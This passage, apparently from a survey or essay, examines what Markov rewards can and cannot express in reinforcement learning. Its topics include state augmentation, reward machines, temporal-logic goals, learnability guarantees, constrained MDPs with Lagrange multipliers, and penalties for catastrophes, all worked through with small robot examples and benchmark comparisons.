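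The paper's experiments estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by testing 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each setting. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, with a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some but not all of these tasks. The proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as the two-room example suggests. These results show that failures aren't confined to hand-picked cases, but not how often designers will meet them, because few people want a random set of policies.

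In a second experiment, an agent learned to move around a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways. The linear program produced a reward from two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 repetitions, the agent trained with this reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had a large advantage because the designer had to know the right policies to build it.

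### Adding memory to the state

When a goal depends on the past, the usual fix is state augmentation, which adds the relevant part of the past to the state. Suppose the delivery robot is at a customer's door and should hand over the parcel only after ringing the bell. It can ring the bell, which leaves it at the door, or hand over the parcel, which ends the run.

A designer might give a reward of 10 for handing over the parcel and a bonus b for ringing. With γ = 0.9, handing it over at once is worth 10 and ringing once first is worth b + 9, so b must be more than 1. With b = 1.5, ringing once and then handing over the parcel is worth 10.5, but ringing forever is worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15. Any bonus large enough to make the robot ring once also makes it ring again, because the door looks the same after the first ring.

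To fix this, the designer splits the state "at the door" into "at the door, bell not rung" and "at the door, bell rung". Ringing moves the robot from the first to the second, where it stays if it rings again. Handing over the parcel now earns 10 after a ring and 0 otherwise, and ringing itself earns nothing. Handing over the parcel at once is worth 0, doing so after one ring is worth 9, and doing so after two rings is worth 8.1. The robot must also be able to observe whether the bell has been rung, because otherwise a deterministic stationary policy would take the same action every time the robot was at the door.

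A running total works in the same way. Suppose the designer wants the robot to bump against walls no more than three times per delivery. The state includes a counter with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "over", and each bump moves it up by one. A delivery earns a reward of 10 unless the counter is at "over". In a building with 100 locations, this makes 500 states. If a bump can add any fraction to the total, the total has infinitely many possible values, and the designer may have to round it. The reward can now depend on whether the robot has exceeded the limit, but the robot may still risk exceeding it when the odds are good enough.

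Memory also keeps a reward from penalising the same failure many times. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for a single step. The other avoids bad states unless, with probability p, the agent enters one and stays there forever. The second route is better for this goal because the first always fails.

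Suppose the first route to a goal always spends one step in a bad state, while the second avoids bad states unless the agent gets stuck in one forever, which happens with probability p. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step in a bad state carries a penalty of r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the agent choose the second route. If p is 0.3, no penalty does, because the expected penalty is higher on the second route than on the first. Getting stuck carries a total penalty of r + 0.8r + 0.64r + …, or 5r, so a 30 per cent chance of it gives an expected penalty of 1.5r, compared with r on the first route. If the state records whether the agent has ever entered a bad state, the designer can reward reaching the goal only when it hasn't, and the agent then prefers the second route for every p below 1.

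At p = 0.3, a designer who knew the map could get the right route by setting a different penalty for each bad state, without giving the agent any memory, so Littman and colleagues go too far in concluding that no reward function works. Their example does show that giving every bad state the same penalty fails as a general rule, and a designer needs a rule like that to reuse a goal in an unfamiliar environment.

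### Reward machines

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give this kind of memory a standard format. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. Events in the environment, detected by a separate labelling function, move it from one state to another, and its current state determines which rewards the agent receives. In the bell example, the machine starts in "not rung" and moves to "rung" when the bell sounds. If the robot then hands over the parcel, the machine gives a reward of 10 and stops.

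The agent learns over pairs of environment and machine states. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. The agent can also read the machine's rules, which speeds up learning. For instance, after handing over a parcel without ringing, it can work out what it would have earned if it had rung, and learn from both cases.

A reward machine with one state gives an ordinary Markov reward. With more states, it can handle sequences, loops, conditions and counting up to a fixed limit. No reward machine can count without a limit, so none can check that a robot returned exactly as many boxes as it borrowed when there is no maximum number of boxes.

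### The price of memory

Each fact added to the state multiplies the number of states. Ten independent yes-or-no facts turn each original state into 1,024, and the agent has to learn about each one separately unless it can apply what it learns about one to the others.

The designer also has to know what the agent must remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. A robot that can't remember requests may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it. The paper's algorithms learn from experience what to remember. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn a reward machine from data without being given a list of events. Both methods need a source that already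 provides the history-dependent reward during training. They can spare the agent's programmer from working out what the agent must remember, but somebody still has to decide which histories deserve a reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines what a reward can express when the environment's states are fixed. Adding memory changes that question, because the resulting reward is Markov only over the new states. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the original states left out something that mattered. But the hypothesis becomes trivial if the designer may add the entire past, so it is more useful to ask how much memory a goal needs. One bit is enough for the bell and for the two rooms, and a five-valued counter is enough for the bumps.

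### "Always" and "eventually"

Writing a machine by hand is tedious when the goal is complicated, so some researchers write the goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) and let software build the machine. LTL was first used to specify the correct behaviour of computer systems. It combines statements such as "the robot is at the goal" using "and", "or", "not" and four operators for time: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control problems. Balancing a pole means that the pole is always up, and swinging up a pendulum means that eventually the pendulum is always up.

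An infinite run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, and the agent aims to maximise the probability of satisfying it. This is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility that is 1 for satisfying runs and 0 for the rest. LTL goals are therefore compatible with the four classical axioms about lotteries, and the difficulty is in splitting the utility into rewards for single steps.

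Discounting makes this harder because it reduces the value of later success, even when the goal is only to succeed eventually. Suppose a robot should eventually deliver its parcel, and delivery earns a reward of 1. On the patient route, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and the robot can retry without penalty, so it is certain to deliver in the end. On the hasty route, the robot delivers at once half the time and otherwise crashes. With γ = 0.9, the patient route has a value of 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.09, and the hasty route has a value of 0.5, so a robot that maximises discounted reward takes the hasty route even though it fails half the time.

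Raising γ to 0.999 makes the patient route worth about 0.91, which solves the problem for this route. But on a slower route, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0001, patience is again worth only 0.09. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of states and actions and proves that every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, picks the wrong policy there for some transition probabilities. The same holds for goals of the "always" type. A designer who knew the probabilities could choose a suitable discount, but the agent is usually learning because nobody knows them.

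The theorem applies to discount factors below 1. If the designer gives a reward of 1 for delivery and doesn't discount, the expected total is the probability of ever delivering. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount factor of 1, so the theorem shows a limit of ordinary discounting but doesn't refute the reward hypothesis as they define it.

Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why this still requires memory, using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A long-run average is unaffected by any finite number of steps, so a car that visits once and then waits elsewhere forever has the same average as a car that waits there from the start. A three-state reward machine solves the problem by tracking whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and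 giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL goal, provided the machine has access to the environment's states and actions.

### What a learner can guarantee

Even a perfectly expressed goal may be impossible to learn reliably. Yang and colleagues study this using the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires an algorithm to be very likely to return a near-optimal policy after a number of samples it can fix in advance. They prove that a goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL) meets this standard in all environments only if it is always possible to tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies the goal. "Be at the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually be at the goal" and "never enter the trap" don't.

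An example with two buttons shows why. Each press of one button opens a door to the goal with probability p, and each press of the other opens a door to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which. If it always presses the same button, it is certain to eventually reach the goal or the trap, depending on which button it chose.

If p is one in a million, an agent that presses the buttons 10,000 times has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing either door open. If it sees nothing, it can only guess. To fail with probability at most δ, where δ is below one half, it needs at least

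N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 samples when p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number is enough for every environment.

A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, both buttons are almost useless, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Discounting has the same effect because it gives late events little weight. This makes discounted reward learnable, but also a poor fit for "eventually".

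The theorem is about the worst case, so an agent may still do well where important events are common. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with existing LTL algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A guarantee is possible if the designer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an algorithm can still converge to an optimal policy without that bound, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

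Littman and colleagues change the goal instead, by giving each temporal operator a random deadline. If "always stay safe" has a 10 per cent chance of expiring after each step, a policy with no risk succeeds with probability 1, and one with a risk of 0.001 per step succeeds with probability 0.99. Under the original "always", their chances would be 1 and 0, so a tiny error in estimating the risk could lead the learner to choose the policy that fails. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the guarantee to a broad class of goals in which, as here, the distant future has little effect on the score. The drawback is that a disaster after the deadline no longer counts.

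### Richer languages and learned memory

Researchers have recently tried to overcome the finite memory of reward machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory that can grow during a run. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language designed for checking software while it runs. The language can store values in variables, so a designer can require a robot that goes north some distance to then come back south the same distance, without listing the possible distances.

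After each event, a monitor classifies the goal as permanently satisfied, satisfied for now, not yet satisfied, or no longer possible to satisfy. Donnelly and colleagues also let the agent observe the monitor's memory. Their agents learned history-dependent tasks more effectively than agents trained in an earlier system without this access. But stored values can give the monitor infinitely many states, so an agent can't always learn about each one separately.

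A formula can also be correct and still give too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, where part of that region is a trap it can't leave. The paper's system, AutoSpec, finds the trap by analysing failed runs and removes it from the region. Every run that satisfies the revised formula also satisfies the original, but not vice versa, so a revision may forbid some runs that the designer would have accepted.

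Translating a formula into a machine can be impractical because, in the worst case, the machine's size grows double-exponentially with the number of basic statements in the formula. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a method that avoids building the machine. A neural network, the predictor, learns to estimate from the run so far the probability that the run will satisfy the goal. A second network, the actor, chooses actions using the current state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the machine's memory. The designer only needs a way to label finished runs as successes or failures.

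This method outperformed machine-based methods on LTL tasks, including navigation by a simulated four-legged robot. It also handled a task that no finite machine can represent, in which the agent must do one thing any number of times and then another thing the same number of times.

Brozovich and colleagues prove that the predictor's features can replace the machine's memory, but only if different memory states lead to clearly different chances of success under the policy that generates the training runs. The two-room task can violate this condition. A robot that chooses its second exit at random succeeds half the time whichever exit it took first, so remembering the first exit doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy. If the robot goes right in the second room 70 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 0.7 after a left exit and 0.3 after a right one, and the predictor can then learn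 to distinguish the two first exits.

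## Limits on average cost

Many safety requirements allow some harm but limit the amount. For example, a designer might want a robot to deliver quickly while keeping the average floor damage per delivery below a set level. The standard model for such goals is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, which keeps the reward and the cost (here, floor damage) as separate numbers.

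Suppose a robot chooses once per run between driving fast and driving safely. Driving fast gives a reward of 1 but scuffs the floor, which counts as a cost of 1. Driving safely gives a reward and a cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3. If the robot drives fast with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best permitted policy is to drive fast in 30 per cent of runs.

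The obvious way to turn this into an ordinary reward is to subtract the cost, multiplied by some weight λ, but no weight makes 30 per cent the only optimal value of p. Driving fast is then worth 1 − λ and driving safely is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the robot always drives fast, and its average cost is more than three times the limit. If λ is above 1, it never drives fast and gets no reward. If λ is exactly 1, every value of p gives the same return.

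Changing the reward doesn't help, because under any Markov reward the robot's expected return is linear in p, so it is either highest at one end of p's range or the same for every p.

### The constrained problem

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, sets out the general problem. The environment has several reward functions, r₀ to rₙ, and Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under rᵢ, for a fixed distribution of starting states. The task is to

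maximise J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so "expected cost at most 0.3" becomes "expected return at least −0.3". One of his examples is a government that must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

An ordinary MDP has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a constrained MDP may not. The robot example already shows that the best policy may need to randomise. The best behaviour in one state can also depend on how often runs start in other states. Suppose 60 per cent of runs start at the depot, where the robot can choose its speed, and the rest start in a hallway where it can only drive safely. The hallway runs incur no cost, so the average cost over all runs is 0.6p, and the robot can now drive fast on half of its runs from the depot. If 30 per cent of runs or fewer start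 at the depot, it can drive fast on all of its runs from there.

Remembering the past brings no further benefit, because for any policy there is a stationary one with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the stationary policy picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's visits to the state. Szepesvári also cites a result that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states, so a single budget never requires randomising in more than one.

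When the environment is known, linear programming can find the best policy, with the visit counts as the unknowns. Each state adds an equation that balances visits in against visits out, and each budget adds one inequality. For the robot, the program is to maximise x(fast) subject to x(fast) + x(safe) = 1 and x(fast) ≤ 0.3.

This also shows geometrically why ordinary rewards fail. The possible lists of counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A Markov reward is linear in the counts, so it reaches its maximum at some corner. A budget cuts off part of the solid and creates new corners along the old edges, such as the 30 per cent point between "always safe" and "always fast". If a reward reaches its maximum over the original solid at such a point, it is equally high along the whole edge.

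A designer might prefer a policy that never chooses actions at random. Szepesvári mentions websites and autonomous cars, where random decisions are hard to explain or to answer for. But deterministic policies can be much worse, and checking whether any of them meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N towns exactly once. If a traveller earns a reward of 1 each time they leave home, their discounted return is exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if they come home every N steps, which requires such a trip. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, fix the return at that value.

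### What the right multiplier leaves out

The weight λ is an example of a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price on breaking a constraint. For the robot, the combined objective is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3)

If the robot responds optimally to each λ, the result is 1 − 0.7λ for λ up to 1 and 0.3λ above that. The minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1, and the best permitted policy also earns a reward of 0.3. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier proof that this minimum equals the best permitted reward in constrained MDPs generally.

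The right multiplier therefore gives the highest reward that the budget allows. It also gives the rate at which a looser budget would raise the reward. Here λ = 1, so raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.31 would add 0.01. But the multiplier doesn't determine how the robot should act, because all policies tie at λ = 1. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock, paper, scissors against someone who picks each move equally often. Every reply does equally well on average, but the opponent could exploit anything other than an even mix.

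A fixed weight sometimes picks out the best policy. Suppose the robot can also drive at a brisk speed, with a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.3. Always driving briskly is now the best permitted policy, and any weight λ between about 0.57 and 2 makes it the only optimal one.

Even then, the reward does not rank all policies correctly. With λ = 1, a robot that drives briskly 99 per cent of the time and fast the rest has an average cost of 0.307, which breaks the limit. It still scores about 0.3, while a robot that always drives safely scores 0. If training stops before it finds the best policy, this reward can favour a policy that breaks the limit over one that meets it.

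The weight may also need to change when the environment does, even if the limit stays the same. Suppose the reward for driving fast rises to 1.5. With λ = 1, driving fast now scores 0.5 and driving briskly 0.3, so the robot switches to driving fast, even though driving briskly is still the best permitted policy. A designer who had stated the limit directly would not need to change anything.

*Position* (2025), a paper that urges deep-learning researchers to replace fixed penalties with constraints, shows a further problem that mixing policies hides. Its example minimises cos x + c·sin x for x between 0 and π/2, where c is the penalty weight. For every c, the minimum is at one end of the range, although the constrained solution lies inside it. In the robot's case, the right policy at least ties for first place at λ = 1. Here the constrained solution never does, because the curve of possible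 trade-offs is concave and the example does not allow randomising between the two ends. Checking for concavity would require knowing the curve near the limit, which amounts to solving the constrained problem first.

### Only weighted sums

Suppose a designer has rewards R₁ to Rₖ and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁ to Jₖ. Skalse and Abate prove that if some Markov reward on the same states and actions, with the same discount factor, reproduces the ranking of all policies, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ also does. So if no weights work, no such Markov reward exists.

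This again follows from linearity. Two policies with equal returns on every objective must tie under the rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. The return from the single reward is therefore a linear function of the visit counts that depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, so it must be a weighted sum of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining several people's preferences into one group preference.

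Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules. In each case, a single reward works only when the rule has become trivial.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | By one return among policies whose other return reaches a threshold; by that other return below the threshold | All policies reach the threshold, none gets above it, or both rewards rank policies identically |
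| Max-min | By the lowest of the returns | The same return is the lowest for every policy |
| Thresholds | By how many returns reach their thresholds | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
| Lexicographic | By the most important return, with the others as tie-breakers | Any two rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |

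No linear function of p can reproduce the constraint rule's ranking of the robot's policies. The rule ranks policies higher as p rises from 0 to 0.3, but it ranks any policy with p above 0.3 below every permitted policy, and lower still as p increases.

The max-min rule would suit a robot that must divide its time between two buildings and make the worse-served one as well served as possible. The rule is hard to express because it must rank an even split above both extremes, which no linear function can do. Skalse and Abate suggest a different reason, that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. But max-min as they define it depends only on expected returns, so by the result on stationary policies, an agent that randomizes at each step does as well without memory as with it.

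### Two broken axioms

A budget on average cost also conflicts with two of the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. Each outcome can be described by its reward and its slack, which is the limit minus the cost. For example, the outcome (3, −1) has a reward of 3 and a cost 1 above the limit. A lottery over outcomes is permitted if its average slack is at least 0. The designer prefers any permitted lottery to any forbidden one, and prefers more reward among permitted ones.

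Independence requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Let A = (1, 0), B = (3, −1) and C = (0, 2). The designer prefers A to B because B is over the limit. An equal mixture of A and C averages (0.5, 1), and an equal mixture of B and C averages (1.5, 0.5). Both mixtures are within the limit and the second has more reward, so the preference reverses.

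The reversal happens because C uses less than the full cost budget, which leaves room for B's higher cost. Likewise, when the robot sometimes starts in a hallway, those runs use less than the budget and so allow more fast driving on runs from the depot.

Continuity requires that when one outcome ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in between. Let A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (3, −1). The designer prefers A to B and B to C. Because A has no slack, any mixture of A and C that gives C a positive probability is over the limit and therefore worse than B. If C has zero probability, the mixture is just A, which is better than B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so the designer's preferences violate continuity.

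Bowling and colleagues make the same two points with a single example of four histories. The example doesn't quite work, because one history must have room under the limit for the independence argument but exceed the limit for the continuity argument. The pairs above establish both conclusions without that conflict.

### Is a budget a coherent goal?

Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained MDPs "do not always respect our notion" of goals and purposes. On this view, a preference that violates independence is not a coherent goal, so the reward hypothesis can hold even though rewards can't express that preference.

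The reply has a serious argument behind it. Suppose a coin toss decides between C and the designer's own choice of A or B. Before the toss, the designer plans to choose B. If the coin then rules out C, only A and B remain, and the designer prefers A. They would want to abandon their plan, although they have learned nothing they hadn't allowed for. It also seems odd for a robot to scuff the floor because it could have started in a hallway but didn't.

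But people do state budgets and legal limits as limits on averages. Air-quality rules limit annual average pollution. Aircraft makers have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is at most about one in a billion per flight hour. An engineer who has to meet such a limit has a definite task, even if a decision theorist objects to the limit.

The annual average is the weaker of these two examples because it is a fact about what happened during the year. If the state includes a running total, a reward can penalise any year that ends over the limit, and the resulting preference obeys all four classical axioms. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reasonably say that this was the real goal and that the limit on expected cost approximated it. A limit on the probability of failure concerns the lottery itself, so no one can tell from the record of a single flight whether the manufacturer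 complied.

The manufacturer has to meet the limit even if, as the defender can argue, the regulator set it only as a tool for weighing lives against costs sensibly. The designer often knows the limit but not the penalty that would make the learner meet it, and a penalty that works in one environment can fail in another, as in the brisk robot example. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints. He still favours research on single rewards, because a constrained learner can use the same algorithms while a separate process adjusts the weights.

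### Adjusting the multiplier during learning

The most common repair lets the weight change. After each batch of experience, the learner updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

where η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when the agent is being cautious.

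Suppose the robot starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and always makes the best choice for the current λ. Each fast run has a cost of 1, which is 0.7 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.07. Each safe run lowers λ by 0.03. The robot drives fast 15 times in a row before λ passes 1. It then switches back and forth, with about three fast runs for every seven safe ones, because the rises and falls in λ cancel at that ratio. Its long-run average cost therefore matches the limit, but its policy at any moment is either "always fast" or "always safe", so an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one of those two.

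Szepesvári argues that the solution is to update the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. If p rises slightly above 0.3, λ then increases quickly and brings p back down before it has moved far, and the reverse happens below 0.3. If the policy adapts fully before λ changes, p jumps between 0 and 1. He simulated a similar problem with one choice and a threshold of one half, using step sizes of 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one at update k, and only the slow variable converged.

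Yet nearly all the papers he looked at that used two speeds made the multiplier the slow variable, perhaps because this lets researchers reuse ordinary learning algorithms unchanged. He had not seen a complete proof that his own version works, and in his simulation it still oscillated and converged slowly.

Other researchers have tried to damp the oscillation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the multiplier λ as a controller. Its update responds not only to the accumulated error, as the usual one does, but also to the current error and its rate of change, so λ can rise before a violation becomes large. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the earlier updates are special cases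 of it.

A fixed penalty can also work if it applies to the average cost rather than to each step. For example, the robot could maximise p − 2·max(0, p − 0.3). This objective rises until p = 0.3 and then falls, so only the right policy maximises it. It isn't a Markov reward, because the penalty for one fast run depends on how often the robot drives fast on other runs.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a smoothed penalty of this kind, which also gives the agent a small reward for staying under the limit. They state that it gives the constrained solution whenever the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. That seems too strong. For the robot, a penalty factor of 2 and a smoothing parameter of 0.1 put the best p at about 0.23, because the bonus for staying under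 the limit exceeds the reward from the last few fast runs. Their second theorem, which bounds the error, is safer to rely on.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching and make use of the switching. In their main example, an agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room, and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move to a side room, and from a side room it can stay or return to the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem.

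No fixed weights lead the agent to this policy. If time in the side rooms is worth less than time in the centre, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can, so it spends at most half its time in the side rooms, while the policy requires two thirds. If one side room is worth more than the other two rooms, the agent stays there forever. If all three rooms are worth the same, every policy scores the same.

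Their method trains a single policy that takes the current state and the current multipliers as inputs. During training, the policy learns the best response to many values of the multipliers. After training, the multipliers keep changing according to the update rule, and the policy responds to them. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. When the agent has neglected a room for long enough, that room's multiplier passes the threshold and the agent goes there.

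They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1, and that the reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far any one-step reward can be from its requirement. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

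The usual method of updating the policy and the multiplier together also produced the right averages in the three-room problem, but the policy reacted late to changes in the multiplier. In one case, the multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. When the multiplier was included in the state, the policy switched immediately.

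This is a form of state augmentation, and the weighted reward is Markov once the state includes the multipliers. But maximising that reward isn't enough to meet the requirements. A separate rule has to keep updating the multipliers for as long as the agent runs, and the agent must be able to measure its costs after training.

### Fixed penalties and constraints in experiments

Much of the experimental work on constrained learning goes back to Safety Gym, a 2019 set of simulated robot tasks that helped make PPO-Lagrangian a standard baseline. This method combines PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a multiplier that changes during training. *GUARD*, a 2023 benchmark, found that multiplier methods were generally the safest. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep each policy update within the limits, tended to earn about as much reward as unconstrained learning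 but was less safe on the more complex robots.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows one way fixed weights can go wrong. In its experiment, an agent had to avoid lava and save its battery. When the researchers added the penalties directly to the reward, a lava weight of 0.01 already reduced visits to the lava almost to the minimum, and raising the weight as far as 1.0 made little further difference. A designer who wanted an intermediate rate could not have got it by adjusting the weight. Changing the weights had a smoother effect when the researchers first calculated how much better or worse than average each action was on each objective, then applied the weights to those results.

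*MC-CPO* (2026) studies tutoring software whose reward is student engagement, and compares constrained learning with a fixed penalty on learning-related costs. The paper notes that if the engagement reward is large enough, the best policy under the penalty may still keep students engaged at the expense of their learning. In its larger experiments, varying the size of the penalty from 0.05 to 5 had little effect on the results.

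Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward. They wanted a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from arbitrary positions. They first tried five hand-designed rewards, each combining a score for the robot's pose with a penalty for falling. None got the robot into the target pose. They then wrote the task as a set of constraints, such as the final joint angles being within 0.001 radians of the target and the body never touching the floor, and let the learner adjust each constraint's multiplier. The robot stood up in simulation and then in reality.

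The paper doesn't claim that no reward could have worked. The comparison also changed more than the weights, because the constraints covered things the five rewards left out, such as floor contact and body tilt. The paper's best evidence is about the designer's effort. An engineer can choose a limit like "within 0.001 radians" from knowledge of the robot, but has to find the right weight for a pose score by trial and error.

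Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran a broader comparison in *CSPO*, on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows four of the twelve methods. IPO uses a logarithmic penalty, and EPO uses a penalty that a separate network adjusts. CSPO, their own method, updates a multiplier and adds a correction whenever the policy is over the limit. The correction is gentler where small changes to the policy have large effects on cost.

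| Method | Ant: return / cost | PointGoal: return / cost | CarButton: return / cost | Tasks with average cost over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 / 24.3 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 4 of 9 |
| IPO | 3,124 / 26.6 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 1.13 / 34.7 | 8 of 9 |
| EPO | 2,755 / 13.9 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 0.14 / 24.2 | 1 of 9 |
| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0 of 9 |

Of the two penalty methods, IPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, while EPO used only about half its budget on four of the five locomotion tasks and usually earned less reward as a result. PPO-Lagrangian usually came closer to the limit but exceeded it on four tasks, by more than 5 on one of them. All four methods work with the average cost, so these results don't directly test a fixed charge per step like the one in the robot example. Belouadah and colleagues also chose one CSPO setting separately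 for locomotion and navigation.

Results for multiplier methods vary a lot between studies. Stooke and colleagues reported that their controller achieved the best results on Safety Gym at the time. When Belouadah and colleagues tested a version of it, it did well on locomotion but earned only 6.4 on PointGoal, compared with 21.8 for the plain multiplier. Designers still need some trial and error to get a learner to respect the limit, though not to write it down.

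### What an average can hide

The robot that drives fast on 30 per cent of its runs has an average cost exactly equal to the limit, but its cost on each fast run is more than three times the limit.

Trained agents show the same pattern. *Saute RL* (2022) tested a multiplier method on a simulated car. During training, the method's cost averaged about 17 per run, but one run in ten cost at least 51 and one in a hundred cost at least 64. For a learner with no constraint, the figures were about 20, 52 and 68, so the multiplier barely changed the worst runs.

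*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents went over budget as well as their average cost. The agents adapt to a new task from experience without changing their trained weights. A method called A-Lag makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, using a multiplier that it updates after each episode. Agents using A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without the multiplier in all five environments, and a lower final return in four. They also had a lower average cost than agents with fixed multipliers in four environments. In the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, both their cost and their return were higher.

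Average cost was a poor guide to how often agents exceeded the limit. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent with A-Lag had a lower average cost than the agent without it but exceeded the limit in more episodes (15.8 per cent against 12.3). In Ant, the agent with A-Lag exceeded the limit about half as often (18.4 per cent against 35.6) but by about twice as much each time, so the average excess was the same.

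## Hard limits and absolute priorities

A limit on average cost allows some runs to exceed it. Some designers want something stricter, such as a limit that holds on every run, or a ban on a catastrophe regardless of the benefits. They usually first try giving the catastrophe a very large penalty.

If the penalty for a catastrophe is M, an agent that maximises expected return accepts a catastrophe risk of ε for a gain of g whenever g is greater than εM. With a penalty of 1,000,000 and a risk of one in 10 million, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the agent takes the risk for a gain of 1. If it takes the same risk 10 million times, it has a 63 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. A penalty of 100 million would deter it from this risk, but not from a risk of one in a billion. For any finite penalty, the agent will take a small enough risk in exchange for a gain, because preferences based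 on expected return satisfy the continuity axiom.

Discounting makes a large finite penalty even less like a hard limit. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000,000 that comes 1,000 steps later is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 1,000,000, or about 43. The agent would accept a 2 per cent chance of that catastrophe for an immediate reward of 1.

### When a finite penalty works

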